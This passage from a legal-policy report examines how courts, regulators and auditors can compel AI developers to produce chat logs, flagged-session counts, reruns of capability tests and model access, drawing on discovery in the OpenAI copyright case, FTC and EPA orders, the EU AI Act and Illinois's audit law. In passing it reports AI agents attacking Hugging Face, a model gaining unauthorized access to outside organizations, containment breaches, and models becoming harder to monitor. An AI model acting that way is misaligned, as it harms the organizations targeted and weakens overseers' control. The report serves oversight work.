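In a short order on March 9, 2026, Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs and said she would explain her reasoning in a later opinion. Bloomberg Law reports in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) that the logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the logs as anonymous and "recently discovered", and say the parties were to settle the privacy terms in a confidential conference.

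The 88 million logs appear to be two datasets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had assembled for an internal project on copyrighted text in ChatGPT's answers. The news plaintiffs say that the larger set existed by June 2023 and that OpenAI had already de-identified both. If the plaintiffs are right, the order for these logs required much less extraction than the order for 20 million, because OpenAI's staff had done most of the work years earlier.

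This discovery led to the motion for sanctions. In May 2025, Monaco swore that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content, and that even a prototype would need a full-time engineer. The news plaintiffs argue that his second round of testimony, in April 2026, showed that these statements were false. They want Stein's court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying.

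OpenAI opposed the motion in August. It accused the news organizations of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called the conduct at issue routine in heavily litigated cases.

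Both accounts could be partly true. A tool that searches a prepared research dataset may be useless on a compressed archive of billions of chats, so Monaco's statement could have been accurate about the archive and still have left out what mattered most. The news organizations had asked for a search, and OpenAI had responded by describing the burden of searching everything. By the news organizations' count, it took at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and a second sworn examination to learn what OpenAI already had. An auditor should ask early for a list of the datasets, classifiers and analyses the developer has made for itself, and should have the power to question the engineers who made them.

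By November 2026 the parties had largely moved on from the logs to the main question in the case, fair use. They had asked Stein to rule on it without a trial, and he had allowed 56 outside briefs.

### A secure room for training data

In September 2024, in the same litigation, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single secure room in San Francisco where the news organizations' lawyers and experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided. The court ordered the parties to set it up and work out how to equip it for efficient searches. OpenAI therefore did not have to make copies or run the searches itself, but it had to host the data and supply and maintain the machines.

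The only detailed account comes from the news plaintiffs. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of the machines. The plaintiffs then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run instead.

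OpenAI wanted the news organizations to search its training data themselves, but a year later it wanted to search its chat logs for them. The news organizations also reversed their position. In 2024 they had told the court that OpenAI was "in the best position" to search its own datasets. Users' privacy partly explains OpenAI's change, but each arrangement also benefited OpenAI, because the first left the work to its opponents and the second let it control the results.

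Who runs the search matters less if auditors can check the work. The developer could run the auditor's queries if the auditor can see the code and rerun a few of the queries. If the auditor runs the search, it needs guaranteed computing time, permission to install its tools, and a rule against the developer interrupting or deleting its work.

### Why auditors cannot use these orders directly

Discovery requires a lawsuit. The news organizations could ask for logs because they had sued OpenAI, and they had to show that the logs were relevant to a claim or defense. An auditor with no claim against a developer has no right to discovery, and a researcher who only suspects that a model helps people plan cyberattacks cannot sue to find out.

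The relevance test would also be hard to apply to an audit. Wang could justify ordering OpenAI to produce millions of unrelated conversations because OpenAI had put ordinary use of ChatGPT at issue. An audit has no complaint or defenses to define the issues, so an audit law would have to specify what the auditor is checking before anyone could decide which logs are relevant. A mandate to assess "safety" could justify almost any request, but a reluctant judge could also read it to allow very few.

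The protective order would also need to change. It lets the parties use private material to argue a case before a judge, but an auditor usually has to report to a regulator or the public. An order for an auditor would have to allow publication of counts, error rates and carefully chosen examples while keeping the conversations themselves confidential.

Even so, these orders required OpenAI to do more than an agency would probably have to do under FOIA. OpenAI had to retrieve data from compressed storage and de-identify a vast amount of free text, whereas the *Yeager* court had refused to make an agency rewrite exempt details. An auditor with a statutory right to "reasonably necessary" material could cite the orders to show that such work is feasible and that a court has found it proportionate. The orders would not help with Request D, the repeat of a dangerous-capability test, because they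 covered existing conversations and did not require OpenAI to run a model to produce new ones.

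## When a government can order a company to make something new

The rule that an agency need not create records comes from FOIA, which gives the public a right only to records. No general principle stops a government from making someone calculate, explain or test something. A company must file a tax return, for example, even though it has to calculate the figures and prepare the document first. Other statutes let agencies order a company to compile statistics or run laboratory experiments that it might never have done for itself. Private auditors cannot use most of these powers, but a legislature writing an audit law could copy them, along with the limits that courts have set on them.

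### Statistics and sworn answers

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, order companies to file special reports and answer specific questions in writing. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. The template, the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), gave each company 45 days to respond and required an official to swear to the answers.

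A company could answer some of the questions by copying files, but many required new calculations. It had to report the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of users' daily chat sessions for each age group in every month since January 2022. It had to list its 100 most popular characters for every year, ranked three ways. It also had to count complaints by topic and hand over de-identified copies of them. Request B, the count of flagged agent sessions, would have been one of the easier items on this list.

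The order did not require a company to collect information it lacked. A company that could not answer a question fully had to give what it had and explain what was missing and why. It is therefore uncertain how section 6(b) would apply to Request C, the sample of transcripts labelled for a new behaviour. For example, the FTC asked for statistics on how often chatbots produced sexually themed output. A company that had kept its conversations but never classified them could say that it had no such statistics. Whether or not that argument succeeded, the company would have admitted under oath that it had never measured how often this happened. The FTC could reply that the company had the conversations, and that the percentiles did not exist either until someone computed them.

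The procedure would also suit an audit. Each company had 14 days to identify the questions it could not answer from its own information. The FTC encouraged companies to propose narrower searches and to have people who knew their data systems talk to FTC staff. The news organizations suing OpenAI spent well over a year finding out which datasets it had, and an early meeting like this might have saved them much of that time.

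The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce a section 6(b) order, and that a recipient can petition the FTC to limit or quash it. In the leading case on such demands, *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had used section 6(b) to order salt producers to file detailed reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order against collusion. Justice Jackson, writing for the Supreme Court, held that a demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is "not too indefinite" and the information is "reasonably relevant". An agency could even act out of "official curiosity" about whether a company was obeying the law. Jackson accepted that a demand could be too sweeping, but he expected companies to ask the agency for easier terms before complaining to a court.

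Companies seldom defeat these demands by objecting to the burden. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the D.C. Circuit said that judges would not ease a demand unless compliance threatened to "unduly disrupt or seriously hinder" a company's normal operations. A year later it enforced section 6(b) orders that made large manufacturers report their finances by line of business, although the manufacturers objected that their accounts did not follow those categories. A large AI developer would struggle to show such disruption. OpenAI expected that de-identifying its sample of chats would take computing power and a few days of engineering time, which would hardly have disrupted ChatGPT.

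*Morton Salt* helps only an agency that already has statutory authority, so an auditor whose only authority is a contract gains nothing from it. Section 6(b) is also an awkward tool for checking one developer's safety claims. According to DLA Piper, a 6(b) study usually produces a staff report with recommendations and is formally separate from law enforcement.

### Orders to run a test

Section 6(b) would not get an auditor the results of Request D, the repeat of a dangerous-capability test on an earlier checkpoint, because those results would not exist until someone ran the model. However, Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act lets the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order companies that make or process a chemical to test it at their own expense.

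The EPA's *Order under Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, for example, required 3M and Wacker to "develop and submit" data on NMeFOSE, one of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS. The tests included a study of how the body absorbs and eliminates the chemical after inhalation. Depending on how long the chemical stayed in the body, the companies might also have to study the effects of repeated doses, including effects on reproduction.

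In October 2024 the EPA issued a test order for another PFAS. The companies could run the tests or submit existing data that they believed the EPA had missed, according to the National Law Review, and the EPA encouraged them to test jointly. The statute requires testing in tiers, so that early results help determine whether later tests are necessary. Tiered testing would also work well for AI. A developer could start with a cheap automated test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and pay for weeks of work by human experts only if the model did well.

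The cost of these orders is disputed. A manager of industry testing groups, whose comments Bergeson & Campbell reproduce, told the EPA that its estimates of the burden are lower than recipients typically experience. An AI regulator would probably underestimate costs at first, because the cost of a test depends on how much computing power and expert help it takes to get a model's best performance.

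The EPA also has to justify each order. In a 2024 case brought by the Vinyl Institute, an industry group, the D.C. Circuit set aside an order to test a solvent's effects on birds. According to the testing manager's comments, the ruling says the EPA must show by substantial evidence, in the order or the public record, that it has met the statute's requirements. Among other things, the statute requires the EPA to explain why it needs new information and how it has used what is already available. An AI regulator under a similar rule would have to read a developer's existing evaluations and identify what they left out before ordering a new one.

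Recipients do challenge these orders. The Fluorotelomer Consortium's *Petition for Review* (2024) asked the D.C. Circuit to review the October order. By June 2026 the EPA had not issued another order, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026).

Congress would have to pass a new law to create such a power over AI models. The comparison with chemicals has limits because the EPA can cite international test guidelines that stay in use for years, while tests of dangerous capabilities go out of date with each generation of models. An AI statute would therefore do better to specify what a test must measure than to name a particular test.

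### An explanation of one decision

European data-protection law can require a company to write an explanation it has never written before. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because they failed an automated credit assessment. EU law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, said the logic was a trade secret.

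The Court of Justice held that the company had to explain, in a form the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. This is the opposite of the position under FOIA, because the company cannot satisfy the duty with the document it already has. It may have to write a new one, and might even have to rerun its scoring system on altered data to find out how the result would have changed.

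Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. A company that claims them must show the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. An audit law could use the same procedure when a developer says an answer would reveal too much.

The right belongs to a person about whom a company has made a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, so an auditor cannot use it to study large numbers of decisions about other people. The right would also be hard to apply to a language model that screened job applicants. The Court asked for the principles "actually applied", but the model could write a plausible account of why it had rejected someone that might not describe the computation that produced the rejection.

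### What the European Commission can demand

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) for the documentation the act requires, or for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider is complying. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Since Article 91 covers information as well as documents, a provider could not refuse simply because it had no finished document. The article does not specify how much new analysis a provider must do.

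The Commission could start using these powers on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists their subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Each request was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and is bound only by a formal decision, but under Article 91 a provider "shall supply the information requested".

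The Commission then turned to the summer's security incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

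According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report all instances in which models had breached containment, whether these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. To list these instances, employees would have to search the records of many tests and decide what counts as a breach. An agency could refuse to do that under FOIA because it is research. The companies are also under pressure to search thoroughly, because the Commission asked for "all" instances and can fine them for an incomplete answer, and Article 91 does not limit their duty to a reasonable search.

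Older competition cases suggest how EU judges might limit these requests. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a demand for information from a cement maker because the Commission had explained its purpose too vaguely. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court held that the Commission may compel a company to provide facts and documents, but not answers that would amount to admitting an infringement. The Commission could therefore probably make a developer list its containment failures, but not make it say that they broke the law.

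The act may also not cover these incidents. It exempts research and testing on models before their release, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption applies here. The exemption is a weaker objection to a request for information, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models that the act covers, and an escape during testing is evidence of how well they manage risk in general. It would matter more if the Commission wanted to examine an unreleased model itself.

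According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the answers given under Article 91 are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm such as loss of control over AI or help with biological attacks. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission may then request access to the model through an API, an interface that lets outside software use it, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

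The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out the procedure. A decision requesting access must specify the tools, components and deadline, and may set a minimum speed for the service. It can cover the model's weights, the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running. It can also cover every level of access the developer's own employees have. The developer may object to the outside experts the Commission appoints, for example because they recently worked for a competitor, and may ask for more time.

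The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The music publishers suing Anthropic had raised a similar concern, that Anthropic would learn what they were looking for. Developers may be reluctant to turn off logging, because access logs also help protect a model from theft.

Article 92 would give the Commission much of Request D, but the Commission's experts would design and run the test, and the developer would provide a working model and the machines. Recording activations seems to fall within inspecting the system's state. An earlier checkpoint is less certain, because the article refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a developer could argue that a checkpoint it never released is a different model. The developer could also argue that the implementing regulation cannot extend the article to weights, which it does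 not mention. That argument would probably fail, because "further appropriate technical means" is broad.

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter to the European Council in which civil-society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with evaluations and fines to follow the requests for information. The AI Office is preparing for more intrusive work, and the Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts' advice on "embedded evaluations".

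Article 12 of the act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically in logs. FOIA, by contrast, lets an agency answer that it never kept the records. Under Article 21, a national authority that gives its reasons can get access to the logs the provider controls, as the system generated them. The article does not mention labelling the logs or joining them to other data, although the provider must separately supply the information needed to show that its system complies.

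These rules would not ordinarily cover a general chatbot, and authorities cannot use them yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

### Source code and software that nobody has written

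Once the conditions for an evaluation are met, Article 92 lets the Commission ask for source code without first trying an API. US tax law gives source code more protection. Under section 7612 of the Internal Revenue Code, added in 1998, the tax authorities generally cannot demand the source code of commercial tax or accounting software unless they meet three conditions. They must be unable to reasonably check a tax return from the taxpayer's records or by running the program, identify the part of the code they need, and find that their need outweighs the risk of exposing trade secrets. The protection does not apply to criminal tax investigations or to software that a taxpayer developed mainly for its own use.

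Section 7612 does not cover AI models, but developers might well ask for a similar rule that would require an auditor to test a model through its inputs and outputs before seeing its internals. That would be reasonable for many audits, since access to internals did not always help most in the simulations by Goyal and colleagues. The rule would work badly if the developer was deceiving the auditor, because the model might pass the output tests and the auditor could not show that those tests were inadequate.

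Section 7612 concerns code that already exists. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. Apple would have had to write a new version of its operating system without the features that blocked repeated guesses at the passcode. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

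The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that help them exercise their powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court had used it to make a phone company help install a device that recorded the numbers a customer dialed. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how burdensome the help would be, and whether the government needed it. Apple replied that it had no connection to the crime, that the software would endanger other customers if it leaked, and that Congress had never authorized such an order. The FBI then found another way into the phone, and the case ended without a ruling on Apple's objections. By then, another magistrate judge had refused to order Apple to unlock a phone in a Brooklyn drug case, holding that the Act did not allow it.

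Most of Apple's arguments would be weaker in an AI audit. A developer under audit is the subject of the inquiry rather than a bystander, and a script that counts monitoring flags would not endanger anyone if it leaked. An audit law that expressly required developers to write such scripts would also answer the objection about Congress. The argument about danger would still matter for some tests. An auditor might want a version of the model without its usual safeguards to find out what it could do if misused, and that version could be dangerous if someone stole it.

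### Opinions about speech

Apple also argued that an order to write code would violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. No court ruled on that argument in the San Bernardino case. But in 2024, the Ninth Circuit found that parts of two California laws probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies write reports.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report whether and how their rules defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and to provide enforcement statistics. The attorney general was to publish the reports. The judges objected that each company would have to describe its policies in the state's terms and, in effect, take a position on controversial kinds of speech.

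*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a children's privacy law. Before offering a new online product that children were likely to use, a business had to assess whether the product could expose them to harmful content and plan how to reduce that risk. The attorney general could demand these assessments but had to keep them confidential. The court still ruled against the requirement, so a promise of secrecy does not by itself make a compelled report lawful. The judges objected to making a business decide which content was harmful, but suggested that the state might be able to make companies measure and report other kinds of risk.

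These rulings leave governments considerable room to require AI audits. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave governments more freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a company's own services. A count of flagged sessions probably qualifies, and so does the rate at which a model completes a hacking task. The FTC's question about sexually themed output qualifies less clearly because it singles out a kind of content, although it asks for numbers. A law that made a developer assess whether its model spreads disinformation would be at real risk of being struck down.

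For Request C, the choice of label therefore matters in American constitutional law, much as it does under the British test of whether competent readers would agree. A developer would have little basis for objecting under the First Amendment to marking the transcripts in which an agent deleted files. If the auditor wants to know which transcripts contain extremist views, it would be safer for the developer to hand over the sample and let the auditor judge.

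## Audit and research rights created by statute

Private auditors and researchers cannot use most of the powers a government has to demand new work from a company, so they depend on rights that legislatures create. Illinois has enacted the first American law that requires AI developers to undergo outside audits, and the European Union lets approved researchers obtain data from the largest online services. Both laws are vague about how much work a company must do to produce what an outsider asks for.

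### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 7, 2026. Its audit rule covers "large frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a related California bill.

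The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

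Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the audit as a check on compliance with the whole Act. But the audit clause refers only to "this Section", and the duty to report serious incidents to the state is in a different section, section 15. A developer could therefore resist Request B, the count of agent sessions that its monitors flagged, by arguing that the flags concern incidents and fall outside the audit.

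The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Suppose the developer promises in the framework that staff will review every flagged session within two days. The auditor cannot check that promise without knowing how many sessions the monitors flagged.

The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. But it can limit the auditor's note-taking, require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, and forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove anything. The Act allows these restrictions to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security and public safety. It does not mention users' privacy, which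 other laws would have to protect.

On-site review can reduce the work of extraction. OpenAI de-identified its ChatGPT logs more heavily because outsiders were going to receive all of them. A developer may not need to remove as much from transcripts that an auditor reads in the developer's office under a duty of confidentiality.

But a ban on copying would also stop the auditor from taking over some of the work, as the ACLU proposed to do by joining ICE's tables itself. An auditor who may not copy anything has to use the developer's machines, so the right of access is of little use if the auditor cannot run queries on them.

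### What "materials" could include

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "materials". No court has interpreted the word in an audit dispute, because the first audits are not due until 2028.

A developer would first argue that "access" covers only what already exists, since an auditor can have access to a database or a report, but hardly to a count that nobody has made. The clause gives published documents as its example of "materials", and its security rules concern copying and removing things, which suggests that legislators were thinking of files. Elsewhere, the Act explicitly requires developers to produce new things, such as when they must "write" a framework and provide summaries in a machine-readable format. The audit clause has no similar instruction to write or compute anything for the auditor.

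These arguments are reasonable, but the auditor has better ones. Legislators chose "materials" over the narrower "records" or "documents", put "all" in front of it and added "including, but not limited to" before the example. They were also working with open-records law, because the same bill amended the state's Freedom of Information Act. That act expressly creates no obligation to prepare a record that a public body does not already have, but the audit clause contains no such exception.

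The auditor's duties also support a broad reading. The auditor must give a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditing standards for American public companies list recalculation and reperformance among the ways to gather evidence. Reperformance means that the auditor independently repeats a procedure the company's staff originally carried out. An auditor who could read only finished documents could not use either method.

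For Request B, a court might not have to decide whether a count is a "material". The developer's monitoring database surely is one if the auditor needs it to assess how the developer handles flags. People read a database by querying it, so access should include running a query or having an employee run it. The developer could choose between the two, but a screen that displays one session at a time could not reasonably count as access.

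Request C is for a de-identified sample of transcripts labelled for a new behavior. The transcripts are materials, and the auditor can choose the sample, but its claim to the labels is weaker. The Act requires the auditor to conduct the audit, and deciding which transcripts show a behavior is a large part of that job. The developer could therefore refuse to do the labelling, but it should not then be able to restrict note-taking so tightly that the auditor cannot record labels. The Act lets a developer restrict how an auditor uses materials, but a restriction that made the audit impossible would defeat the auditor's right of access.

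The clause gives much less support for Request D, the repeat of a dangerous-capability test on an earlier checkpoint. The saved checkpoint may count as a material, but running it is an activity. An Illinois auditor also checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the model is safe. If the framework called for a test and the developer's records show that it ran one, a repeat may seem unnecessary.

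The ban on false statements offers a way around this, because it is in section 10 and the auditor therefore has to check compliance with it. If a developer announced that its model could not help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, and the stored transcripts left real doubt about how well the developer had tested it, running a new test might be the only good way to find out whether the statement was misleading. But the developer would have a defense if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and an auditor could often assess that from what the developer knew at the time, without a new test.

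### A limit on need, with no stated limit on effort

"Reasonably necessary" describes how much the auditor needs the material. The Act has no cap on hours, no test of undue burden and no rule for sharing costs. On the most natural reading, the clause covers a document the auditor cannot do without, even if it is expensive to produce, but not one unrelated to section 10. A judge might still consider cost when deciding what is "reasonably" necessary, especially if a developer showed that a small sample would answer the question nearly as well. The auditor only has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", which makes it harder to insist on every log.

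Other drafts show what Illinois legislators could have written. AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, would give auditors any "available information" that is reasonably necessary. A developer that had never run the query could argue that the results were not "available". According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, would require "timely access to unredacted materials, personnel, and records". "Materials" presumably covers more than "records", since both are listed, though legislative drafters often string together near-synonyms. Access to personnel would help an auditor just as much, because an engineer can explain which tables exist and which are reliable.

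Anthropic proposed its own version in June 2026. Evaluators would get the unredacted risk report, access to the company's most capable models, and the chance to ask relevant questions and "receive reasonable responses". A duty to answer questions goes further than a duty to share files, because the developer may have to work out an answer that isn't in any file. For example, the number of sessions a developer's monitors flagged is certainly relevant, but the developer could still dispute whether a reasonable response requires it to write new code to count them.

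Illinois's emergency management agency may designate a federal law whose requirements, including those for audits, are equivalent to or stricter than the Illinois Act's. A developer that complied with that law would then also comply with the Illinois Act. If Congress adopted the federal draft and the agency designated it, auditors might rely on its list of materials, personnel and records instead of the Illinois Act's provisions.

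### What happens if the developer refuses

Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, so an auditor who cannot get a count has no claim of its own. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation, which is about 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer the audit rule covers, and $3 million for later ones. The list of punishable violations does not mention refusing access, but it does include failing to have an audit performed "as required by subsection (d)". The attorney general could plausibly argue that an audit without the necessary materials does not meet that requirement, but testing the argument would take a lawsuit.

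The published report may give an auditor more influence. The auditor must describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, and the developer must publish the report within 30 days with only the redactions the Act permits. An auditor could write that it asked for six months of flags and the developer declined to count them. The developer could not easily redact that sentence as a trade secret, and it would have to describe and justify the redaction if it tried.

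The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It cannot make payment depend on the results, but nothing in the Act prevents it from choosing someone else the next year, so an auditor who wants to be hired again might not write an unfavorable report. Latham & Watkins advises developers to build their security rules into auditors' contracts early. Auditors would benefit from negotiating queries, computing time and access to engineers in the same contracts, so that they don't have to rely on the developer's goodwill later.

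### What the developer has to keep

Even with a broad right of access, an auditor can't obtain data the developer has deleted. The Illinois Act has two retention rules, and neither covers logs. A developer must keep the unredacted audit report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. It must also keep, for five years, any information it redacts from a document it publishes under section 10.

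These rules preserve finished writing. If a developer blacked out a test score in a published summary, a later auditor could still see the score, but the developer would not have to keep the test's transcripts, its settings or the checkpoint that was tested. For Request A, the finished evaluation report, the rules help only with passages that the developer redacted from something it had to publish, and they don't help with the other three requests.

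Suppose an auditor starts work in April 2028 and asks for the sessions flagged since October, but the developer deletes its logs after 30 days. If the monitor writes each flag to a separate table that the developer keeps, the auditor can still learn how many sessions were flagged. But the auditor can read only the sessions from the last 30 days, so cannot tell whether staff handled the earlier ones properly. Unlike the judge in the OpenAI case, the Illinois auditor cannot order the developer to stop deleting logs.

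The developer's own framework can fill the gap, because the Act requires a developer to comply with what it has published and lets the attorney general seek a penalty if it doesn't. A developer that promised to keep agent logs for a year would have to do so. But this gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. An auditor can ask for monthly counts of flagged sessions if the developer has promised them, but has to prove that a count is necessary if the developer has promised only "appropriate monitoring."

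An earlier version of New York's frontier AI law, which legislators passed in June 2025, contained a rule better suited to evaluations. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Such a rule would prevent a developer from making replication impossible by losing the instructions, though it would not compel anyone to repeat a test.

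An auditor's own files could also preserve evidence. A 2025 version of *AB 1405*, the California Legislature's bill on AI auditors, required auditors to keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years. In Illinois, a developer may forbid the auditor to keep any materials. If the developer does this and later deletes its logs, the next auditor cannot check whether the flag rate has fallen since last year.

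### California and New York

California considered an audit right much like the one in Illinois. An earlier version of SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required yearly audits with access to "any materials reasonably necessary". The bill delayed the audits to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to *SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill became law.

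The remaining duties under SB 53 are mostly to disclose information. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, with redactions for trade secrets and security. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the office must keep those summaries confidential. An outside auditor cannot use SB 53 to request the data behind these disclosures and reports.

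*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while it "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". Judging by the statute's text, California has so far relied more on trust than on verification. A state official who reads a one-page summary can ask whether it is consistent with the developer's framework, but has to look elsewhere in the law for a way to get the underlying transcripts.

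Two later laws deal with auditors but don't require developers to give them anything to audit. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one or undergo an audit as a condition of operating a model in California. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

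Developers still have some reason to volunteer. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that it underwent an audit under an SB 813 standard is relevant to the case but not conclusive. A developer that wanted this benefit would have to agree with its auditor on what to extract, and a jury would presumably give less weight to an audit in which the developer refused every query.

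AB 1405, which became law on the same day, regulates auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 2029, and after that only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. Auditors must be independent of the companies they audit and give each company a signed report. The digest describes no right of access to a developer's data.

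The strongest California proposal is the ASSURE Act (AB 1), which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026, to strengthen SB 53. The previous summer, the public had learned about several failures of control mainly because companies chose to report them. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it was unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face had met SB 53's reporting threshold.

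The bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. It would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about a serious incident. Because the state would assign the evaluators, they would not depend on the developer for next year's work, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of the Illinois system. The author's summary does not specify what the evaluators could see or how much work they could ask of the developer's staff. The word "information" in the emergency power could matter a good deal because it covers an answer more naturally than "materials" does.

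New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Latham & Watkins reports that it requires developers to publish a framework, issue transparency reports, give notice of serious incidents within 72 hours and register every two years. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks but do not have to submit to an audit.

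The table compares these laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who can ask | What they can get | Limit on the developer's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | An auditor the developer hires each year | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None stated, but a judge might infer one from "reasonably" |
| California SB 53 | The public and state officials | Frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports in set forms | No audit requests to limit |
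| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | An auditor the developer chooses to hire | Whatever the contract provides | Whatever the contract provides |
| New York RAISE Act | The public and state officials | Frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | No audit requests to limit |
| California ASSURE bill | State-assigned evaluators and the emergency office | Evaluators inside the company, and information about incidents | None in the author's summary |
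| Great American AI Act draft | A federally licensed auditor, twice a year | Materials, personnel and records | None in the California committee's description |

### Whether auditors would be too subjective

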